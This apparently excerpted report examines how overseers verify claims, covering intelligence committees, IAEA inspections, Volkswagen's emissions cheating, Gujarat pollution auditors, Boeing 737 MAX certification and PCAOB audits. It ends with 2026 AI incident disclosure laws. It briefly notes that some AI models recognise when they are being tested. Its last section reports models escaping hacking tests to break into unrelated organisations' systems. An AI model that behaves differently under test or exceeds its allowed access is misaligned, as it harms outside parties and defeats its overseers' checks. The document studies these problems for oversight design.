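The government refused to let the committee question anyone who had been junior at the time. The prime minister, Theresa May, also ruled out officers who had faced civil or criminal proceedings, because she was unsure how well the law would protect them. That left four officers, who could not discuss specific operations or fill gaps in the timeline, and the committee could not quote them. In March 2017 the committee asked her to reconsider, got no reply, and ended the inquiry early.

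Sparing junior staff a parliamentary inquiry into their superiors' decisions has some merit, but the committee wanted them mainly as witnesses to the facts, and it hears evidence in private. The Justice and Security Act 2013, which governs the committee, already bars anyone from using a witness's evidence against that witness in criminal proceedings, or using it at all in civil or disciplinary proceedings.

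The loss was greatest on questions that are hard to answer from documents, such as why an officer did not report what he saw. When the agencies surveyed their own staff about mistreatment in 2004, the staff reported only 15 of 83 incidents. The committee found the agencies' explanation insufficient and wanted to ask the officers themselves.

Three former staff members came forward voluntarily. One, whom SIS had sent to Iraq in January 2005, said he had been unaware of the guidance on detainees that SIS had issued seven months earlier. An overseer with only the files would have seen that the guidance existed and might easily have assumed that officers had read it.

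### Looking where nobody has declared anything

An inspector can see a place directly instead of relying on documents and witnesses. During the 2007 inquiry, a British chief constable told the committee that police already had the power to board a suspicious aircraft. But they did not have the staff for spot checks on the roughly 1.3 million civilian flights covered by the reporting rules each year. The forms on which pilots had to name everyone on board were a poor substitute for inspection. The customs service said that only about 20% of them were properly completed.

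The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, learned in Iraq that inspecting only agreed places has limits. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had submitted a declaration of its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to count the reactor fuel. They found all of it and correctly reported that it matched Iraq's declaration, but the declaration was incomplete.

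Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a weapons programme in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites that Iraq had not declared. The inspectors' routine visits covered only agreed points in declared facilities. They could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but the agency had never used this power to visit an undeclared site.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. That June a team caught up with a convoy of lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors took photographs, and Iraq soon admitted that it had an enrichment programme.

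More visits to count the declared fuel would not have helped reveal a secret programme. If a country would keep its declared fuel in order with or without a secret programme, even a perfect count is no evidence either way about whether one exists. It is good evidence only that nobody has taken the declared fuel.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997 and that countries choose whether to accept. It enlarged both what a country has to declare and where inspectors may go:

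- The country must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of certain enrichment equipment, including some research that uses no nuclear material.
- It must describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit any of them at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site.
- Inspectors may take swabs and other environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work, including at places outside the declared sites.

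The swabs are useful because uranium and plutonium are hard to clean up completely. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but the agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

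The protocol does not let inspectors search a whole country, so they use satellite images, trade records and intelligence from other governments to decide where to go. A country can also withdraw its cooperation, as Iran did when it stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. The inspectors then lose the information, but everyone knows they have lost it.

### A test that the cars could recognise

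An overseer can check a claim without trusting anyone's account by running its own test, but only if the test is reliable. Carmakers ran most US emissions tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated some in its laboratory. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed because their software detected the test and lowered emissions while it ran.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens met the standard when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

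Because the laboratory test followed a published routine, Volkswagen's software could detect it from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. When it detected a test, it switched the pollution controls fully on. A dirty car with this software would therefore pass just as a clean car would, so regulators could not tell from a pass which kind of car they had tested. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested.

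The road tests revealed a problem but not its cause. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its new diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

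The EPA had reason to suspect that a company might use software to cheat an emissions test, since it had settled with seven makers of truck engines over similar software in 1998. A test is much harder to cheat if the company cannot predict the conditions. The European Union began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017, in addition to laboratory tests.

### What American overseers can demand

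If somebody defies a congressional committee's subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt of Congress, a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to President Trump, each served four months in 2024 for defying subpoenas.

This power is much harder to use against a serving administration, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. In 2012 the House held the attorney general, Eric Holder, in contempt for withholding documents about a failed operation against gun traffickers. President Obama had claimed executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal communications confidential, and Holder's own department declined to prosecute him. The House sued instead, and the two sides settled in 2019, four years after Holder left office.

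The Supreme Court recognised executive privilege in 1974 but held that President Nixon's claim to it had to give way to the needs of a criminal trial. Courts have seldom decided how far the privilege protects an administration from Congress, so the two sides usually negotiate. Delay favours the administration because a House subpoena expires when the Congress that issued it ends, after two years at most.

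GAO, Congress's audit office, has a legal right to agency records. If an agency refuses, GAO can make a formal written demand, wait 20 days for an answer, report the refusal to Congress and the president, and sue after another 20 days. But it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It has sued over access to records only once, to learn whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met. A judge dismissed the case in 2002, ruling that GAO had no standing, and in 2017 Congress passed a law to strengthen GAO's right to sue.

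The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitled inspectors general to access "all records". In 2010 the FBI began withholding some from the Justice Department's inspector general, including evidence from grand juries and wiretaps, because other laws restricted who could see them. The department's lawyers largely sided with the FBI in 2015. An inspector general could then get some of the records only if senior officials of the department under review agreed that he needed them.

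Congress settled the dispute with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016. An agency may now withhold records from its inspector general only if the law restricting access specifically mentions inspectors general. The heads of several agencies, including the CIA, can still stop an investigation on national security grounds, though they must tell Congress. Most inspectors general also cannot compel former employees to testify, so a witness can sometimes avoid questions by resigning.

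### Canada's "trust but verify"

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which began work in July 2019, reviews whether the government's national security activities are lawful, reasonable and necessary. Its predecessors each watched a single organisation, but NSIRA can follow a case from one department to another. By law it may see any information the departments hold, however secret, except cabinet confidences.

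NSIRA adopted the phrase "trust but verify" in its 2020 annual report. Reviewers start by accepting what a department provides and then look for independent ways to check it. They regularly review how twelve departments follow a law meant to prevent Canadian complicity in mistreatment by foreign governments, much the same problem that the British committee investigated.

During the pandemic, NSIRA reported that it had been unable to apply its verification process in all twelve departments. It analysed documents and met the departments' experts instead, and called this independent verification. The meetings don't seem fully independent, because the experts work for the departments. The documents are better evidence if NSIRA chose them itself. NSIRA also said it was still developing a way to get the access it needed, which shows that a broad legal right to information does not by itself give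 reviewers access to the right computer.

### Overseers that depend on the overseen

An overseer also needs staff to use its access. The staff of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee belonged to the Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee oversees. In May 2025 the committee declared an "oversight crisis" and accused the Cabinet Office of continued interference (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). In July it repeated that an overseer should not "sit within, and be beholden to, an organisation which it oversees" (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025).

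The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) says that staff shortages and problems with its governance and remit had at times left it unable to perform its legal functions. It made one visit to the intelligence community in the two years to March 2025. The committee did not exist for more than six months of that period, because its members lost their posts when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election and the new committee was not in place until December. The committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) says that the government had agreed to a short-term increase in staff and that recruitment was under way.

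In the United States, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Their successors have the same right to records, but may be more reluctant to use it if they think they could be dismissed for doing so.

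### The case for limits, and the usual answers

The most obvious objection to wide access is that secrets leak. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting a reporter read an unreleased draft of its report on the Iran-contra affair. The usual answer is to restrict access to a few people with security clearance. Members of the British committee are bound by the Official Secrets Act and can read material that the public never sees. In Mohamed's case, the committee read the American intelligence and agreed that the government should not publish it, because doing so could damage cooperation with the United States.

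The British rules also separate what the committee may read from what it may publish. An agency that wants to remove a passage from a report must show how publishing it would do harm. If the committee disagrees, the head of the agency must argue the case before the committee, and the report then goes to the prime minister. Asterisks show readers where text was cut. In 2018 the committee replaced many names and places with code words, which let it describe cases it would otherwise have had to leave out.

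Secure reading rooms keep documents from leaving the building, but whoever runs the room may be able to watch the readers. When Senate staff studied the CIA's interrogation programme, they worked on computers supplied by the agency. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the part of the network reserved for the Senate staff. An overseer is safer with its own room, or at least its own computers.

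Another objection is that officials will stop writing frankly if they expect an overseer to read their memos. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the memos officials chose not to write. The objection better supports delaying an overseer's access until officials finish deliberating than keeping the records closed permanently.

Thorough checking also takes a lot of staff time. In addition to the committee's 30,000 staff hours, MI5 and SIS spent an estimated 41,000 hours, about 25 years of work for one person, on their reviews of 2009 and 2012–14. Sampling can greatly reduce the time needed when the problem is common. If 5% of an agency's files contain a false statement, an overseer who checks 59 files at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

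Random samples are much less useful for rare events. Suppose four of 1.3 million flights in a year carried a secret prisoner. Police who searched a random 1% of flights would board 13,000 aircraft and have only about a 4% chance of finding any of the four. To find something that rare, an overseer usually needs information from someone who knows where it is.

Many countries protect employees who report wrongdoing to an overseer. In American intelligence agencies, an employee with an urgent concern can take it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible. The acting director of national intelligence held it back on the advice of Justice Department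 lawyers. The congressional committees learned of the complaint only because the inspector general wrote to them.

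## Can outside auditors be relied on when the audited body pays them?

An overseer may have the right to inspect everything but too few inspectors to do so. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, is responsible for about 20,000 industrial plants. Overseers in this position often rely on third-party audits, in which an organisation separate from both the overseer and the overseen body examines the body's claims. Auditors may also have skills that the overseer lacks, and the audited body usually pays them, which spares the taxpayer the cost.

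The audited body usually chooses its auditors as well as paying them. Suppose a factory can pick between two licensed laboratories, one that fails 40% of the factories it tests and one that fails 10%. A dirty factory will pick the lenient one. A clean factory has no reason to prefer either, so it picks the cheaper one, which may also be the lenient one because a laboratory that skips some measurements can charge less. The strict laboratory can therefore lose its customers without anyone offering a bribe.

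### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired a certified auditor, who visited in three seasons each year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. (Outside evaluators of AI models do not always have the right to report to anyone but the developer.) An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

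These safeguards did not work well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore probably made up at least some of their readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants that they found eligible for audits by private firms around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

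- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

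Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without having warned the auditors that they might. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat readings put only 41% within it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just below the limit, where it keeps the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

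The table covers all the pollutants together. The last row assumes that auditors never reported a lawful reading as a violation.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that were really within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

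Under the old system, a regulator who knew nothing about a plant could be 56% confident that a given reading was lawful, and an auditor's report of compliance raised that to only 66%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Better auditors do not explain the improvement. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. But the new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of its plants as just below the particulate limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

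### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The average plant discharged 191 milligrams per litre against a legal limit of 30, so a fall of that size would still leave it far above the limit.

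This may be why the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The reductions were mostly in water rather than air pollution, and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% where the reading was under one and a half times the limit. The size of the average effect is somewhat uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

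Honest audits were therefore useful partly because the regulator was willing to punish plants. If it had ignored the reports, plants would have had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant under that system got all the parts. There were too few plants to test them separately.

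Of the new system's parts, pay for accuracy has the best separate evidence, because it started a year after the rest. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the main result, because the researchers did not choose at random who got the accuracy pay, and something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the jump. There is also a hint that repeat readings mattered by themselves. Once the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated there became more accurate.

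Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. An auditor who is paid more but faces no checks can keep the extra money or give some of it back to the plant. If auditors face checks but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still wins them work. If auditors are randomly assigned but paid the old price, they cannot afford to take the measurements. This economic argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

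The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time auditors might have learned to collude with the plants. About 30% of plants in both groups also filed no audit report in a given year, so the regulator would have learned nothing new about them even if every auditor had been honest.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Gujarat's auditors worked for separate firms, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify that new airliners are safe, delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own staff. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives confirm on the FAA's behalf that designs meet its requirements. They know the aircraft far better than most government engineers could, but Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

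The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

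The Democratic staff of a House committee spent 18 months investigating and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), traces several facts that the authorised representatives knew but apparently did not pass on:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew of this test.
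- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns about what faulty sensor readings could do to MCAS. Boeing colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.
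- In 2017 Boeing discovered that a warning light for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet. A representative accepted a plan to fix it in 2020.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act more strongly at low speeds, and within hours Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

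Boeing had a large financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots moving from the older 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. When colleagues brought up possible simulator training in 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote, "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

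In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A representative's failure to object therefore gave FAA officials much less reassurance than the job title suggested.

### What Boeing answered

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of giving the FAA its documents about the 10-second test, and that the rules did not require it to. The committee's staff accepted that in some cases the representatives broke no rule by staying silent.

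The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, reached similar conclusions about the system to those of the Democratic staff report in February 2021. Its agreement matters because Democratic staff might be expected to be hard on a large company and on a regulator under a Republican president. The OIG agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's delegation structure did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough. Boeing's defence is therefore largely correct, but it is evidence of a flaw in the process. An overseer that checks only whether the auditor followed the procedure can miss faults that the procedure was not designed to find.

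In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA group that evaluated the 737 Max, according to the Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021). Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. It admitted misleading regulators but did not plead guilty, according to Michigan Public's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Settlement Over Deadly 737 Max Crashes* (2021). The department would drop the charge if Boeing kept to the agreement for three years. In 2022 a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only individual prosecutors charged.

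In January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May the department decided Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea in return for another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

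The victims' families appealed and lost in March 2026. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash victims* (2026) reports that Boeing's lawyer said at the hearing the company "deeply regrets" the crashes and had taken "extraordinary steps" to improve its internal processes. In May, the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026).

Delegation continued under tighter rules. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each new representative and manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also penalises managers who interfere with representatives' work. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years and proposed fining the company $3.1 million. Part of the reason for the fine, according to the agency, was that a Boeing employee had pressed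 a representative to sign off an aircraft that the representative thought did not meet the standards. This time the representative's complaint evidently reached the regulator. By June 2026 the FAA still had not completed two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations, including one on how to certify new technology in old aircraft models.

### What financial auditing adds

Companies have paid outside accountants to check their books for well over a century, and the profession has developed ways to limit the damage from this arrangement, such as stating how thoroughly the auditor checked.

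Suppose a company claims to have $10 million of goods in its warehouses. In an ordinary audit, which provides *reasonable assurance*, the accountant collects enough evidence to make it unlikely that a serious error goes undetected, for example by watching staff count the goods and matching a sample to invoices. The accountant then gives an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. In a review, which provides *limited assurance*, the accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that do not make sense, such as stock that doubled while sales fell. Accountants doing a review conclude only that nothing has come to their attention that suggests the accounts are wrong.

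The value of the second statement, like that of an overseer's silence, depends on how likely the accountant was to notice a problem. Neither level of assurance is a guarantee, since even a proper audit can miss a clever fraud with forged invoices. An overseer who hears that an outside firm has "independently reviewed" a body's claims should therefore ask which claims the firm reviewed and which level of assurance it gave on them.

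Accountants also have rules on independence. American law tightened them in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from it for consulting than for auditing. A committee of directors who are not managers must now hire the auditor. The auditor may not keep the client's books or sell it most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years. But the company still pays the auditor and can keep the same firm for decades.

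### Who inspects the auditors?

The same 2002 law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund it, so audit firms do not pay the body that inspects them. According to Thomson Reuters, it inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and smaller firms every three years.

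Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers. They record the most serious kind of deficiency when the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table shows how often they recorded this kind of deficiency at the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
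| Big Four audits with a serious deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Flook (2026) reports that the 2025 rates of serious deficiencies ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG, and were 34% at BDO USA and 33% at Grant Thornton, two somewhat smaller firms. Across all the firms it inspected, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found serious deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

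These figures do not mean that a third or two-thirds of accounts are false. If an auditor signs off the $10 million of goods without checking the count, the audit is deficient even if every item is on the shelf. The PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts contain a serious error. An auditor can also do everything the standards require and still miss a fraud. Suppose 20 of 100 audits are deficient, and the accounts are false in one of those 20 and in one of the other 80. The deficiency rate is then 20%, but only 2% of the accounts are false.

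Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so serious deficiencies may be more common in the audits they examine than in all audits. The samples are small too. The board found serious deficiencies in 3 of the 64 Deloitte audits it examined in 2025. Even if it had picked them at random, that result would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

But chance cannot explain all of the recent fall in deficient audits. EY's went from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64 in a single year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, credits the firms with fixing problems found in earlier inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is more doubtful,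 pointing out that improvement would normally slow as the rate neared zero, but it sped up. Meanwhile, the government had replaced the board's leadership and cut its budget (Ellis 2026).

A lower deficiency rate can come from better audits or from less thorough inspections, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. The inspectors were still finding many faults at BDO USA and Grant Thornton, so they had not stopped looking. But rates have swung like this before. PwC's fell from 30% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2020, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB 2021 inspection reports*. To find out which explanation is right, a second team could reinspect some of the same audits without knowing the first team's results.

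The public also sees only part of what the inspectors find. By law, the board must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but an investor choosing between two auditors cannot tell whether either has unpublished criticisms.

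### Remedies, tested and untested

Repeat checks are probably the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy, since an overseer can add them without changing who hires the auditor. They work best when someone can measure the same thing again soon. Another laboratory can sample a factory's wastewater ten days later and expect a similar result, but a second engineer who examines a new flight-control system may share the first one's mistaken assumptions, such as how fast a pilot will react.

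Paying auditors for accuracy has the same limitation, because somebody has to know the right answer before the bonus is due. If an auditor judges that a disaster is unlikely, it may take years to test that judgement, and even then one disaster, or none, is weak evidence of whether it was sound.

Random assignment is the most direct way to remove the reward for leniency, but it wastes effort when auditors need a long time to understand a client. A firm that has spent a year learning a bank's systems would have to start again elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time in such cases. Random assignment also requires several competent auditors to choose from. More auditors volunteered in Gujarat than the experiment needed, but finding enough would be a problem in a field with three or four qualified firms.

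A central pool stops the audited body from threatening to cut an auditor's fee, but whoever controls the pool can make the same threat. The PCAOB's experience shows that a government can cut the budget of an inspectorate that industry pays for. Anyone who designs a pool to pay the auditors of AI developers will have to decide who sets its size. Nobody has tested pooled payment by itself in an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

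Legal liability was not part of the experiment either. Investors can sue an accounting firm for a negligent audit, which gives it a reason to be careful even with a client it wants to keep. But the threat of a lawsuit also encourages the firm to concentrate on what it could defend in court, usually that it followed the standards. Boeing and the FAA could both say they had followed the standards on the 737 MAX. Penalties may also be too small or too unlikely to deter misconduct. The criminal fine in Boeing's 2021 settlement was $243.6 million, within the range of what it stood to lose on the Southwest contract alone, although the crashes cost it far more in other ways. In Gujarat the regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but without repeat readings it had little chance of catching them.

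The evidence from Gujarat is more discouraging for rotation than for any other remedy. Auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as lawful, even though the three-year limit was in force throughout. A new auditor has no long friendship with the client to protect but still hopes to be hired again, and the client makes that choice. In financial auditing, rotation can also help because a new firm may find errors that its predecessor missed or hid. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. The United States considered a similar rule in 2002, with the support of three former chairmen of its securities regulator, but decided to require rotation of the audit partner instead of the firm.

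## What did AI developers tell legislators and regulators in 2026, and how much of it could be checked?

In 2026, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI developers) had few legal duties to tell overseers when something went wrong. That summer two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Legislators and regulators learned most of what they know about these events from the companies and could check very little of it.

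### What developers must disclose

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out how to meet those duties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
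|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| False statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The attorney general can sue over them | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who assess or manage the gravest risks | No protection of its own | The EU's general whistleblower law applies |
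| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The rule on false statements in California's SB 53 covers what a developer says to anyone, so it could apply to a letter to a member of Congress. Such a letter may fall outside the federal crime of making false statements if no committee asked for it. But the California rule excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with authority to address the problem, but not those who report to a journalist.

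The European Commission has had much stronger powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. It can also fine a developer for an incomplete answer, while American law makes omissions hard to punish.

A fine deters a lie only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from lying. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could avoid a delay worth $50 million by hiding an incident. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which would not deter the developer even if the state caught every lie. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million, so a chance of detection of about 8% would be enough if the Commission imposed the maximum.

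A developer cannot be fined for failing to disclose an event it had no duty to report. Under SB 53, a reportable incident generally involves a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An incident can also be reportable if a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into a stranger's database without hurting anyone probably does not count. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, as saying that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover that summer's events. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would require developers to report critical safety incidents, according to CFO Dive.

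### Anthropic's July disclosure

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. It published the results on July 30. In three incidents, one of its Claude models had reached the real internet during a hacking test and entered the systems of an organisation unconnected to the test.

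Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April. The company had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It deserves some credit for looking for embarrassing facts that nobody else seems to have had.

But the post also contained reassurances. Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It said that the safeguards it uses on its publicly available models, but had switched off for the tests, would have blocked the behaviour. It also called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests, the models had internet access although they had been told they did not. Anthropic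 said they therefore mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

Disconnecting the tests from the internet would largely solve the problem if the models made an honest mistake, but if they ignored evidence that their targets were real, the fault is partly in the models and could reappear elsewhere. Anthropic supported the first explanation mainly with the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. This is weak evidence, because a model that dismissed signs of a real target in favor of a convenient belief would write much the same thing as one that was honestly mistaken.

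### Seventeen questions

Twenty-two House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on August 10. A group of 29 lawmakers, including some who signed the Anthropic letter, wrote to OpenAI, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), asked the company to release the logs of the incidents and answer 17 questions by August 24.

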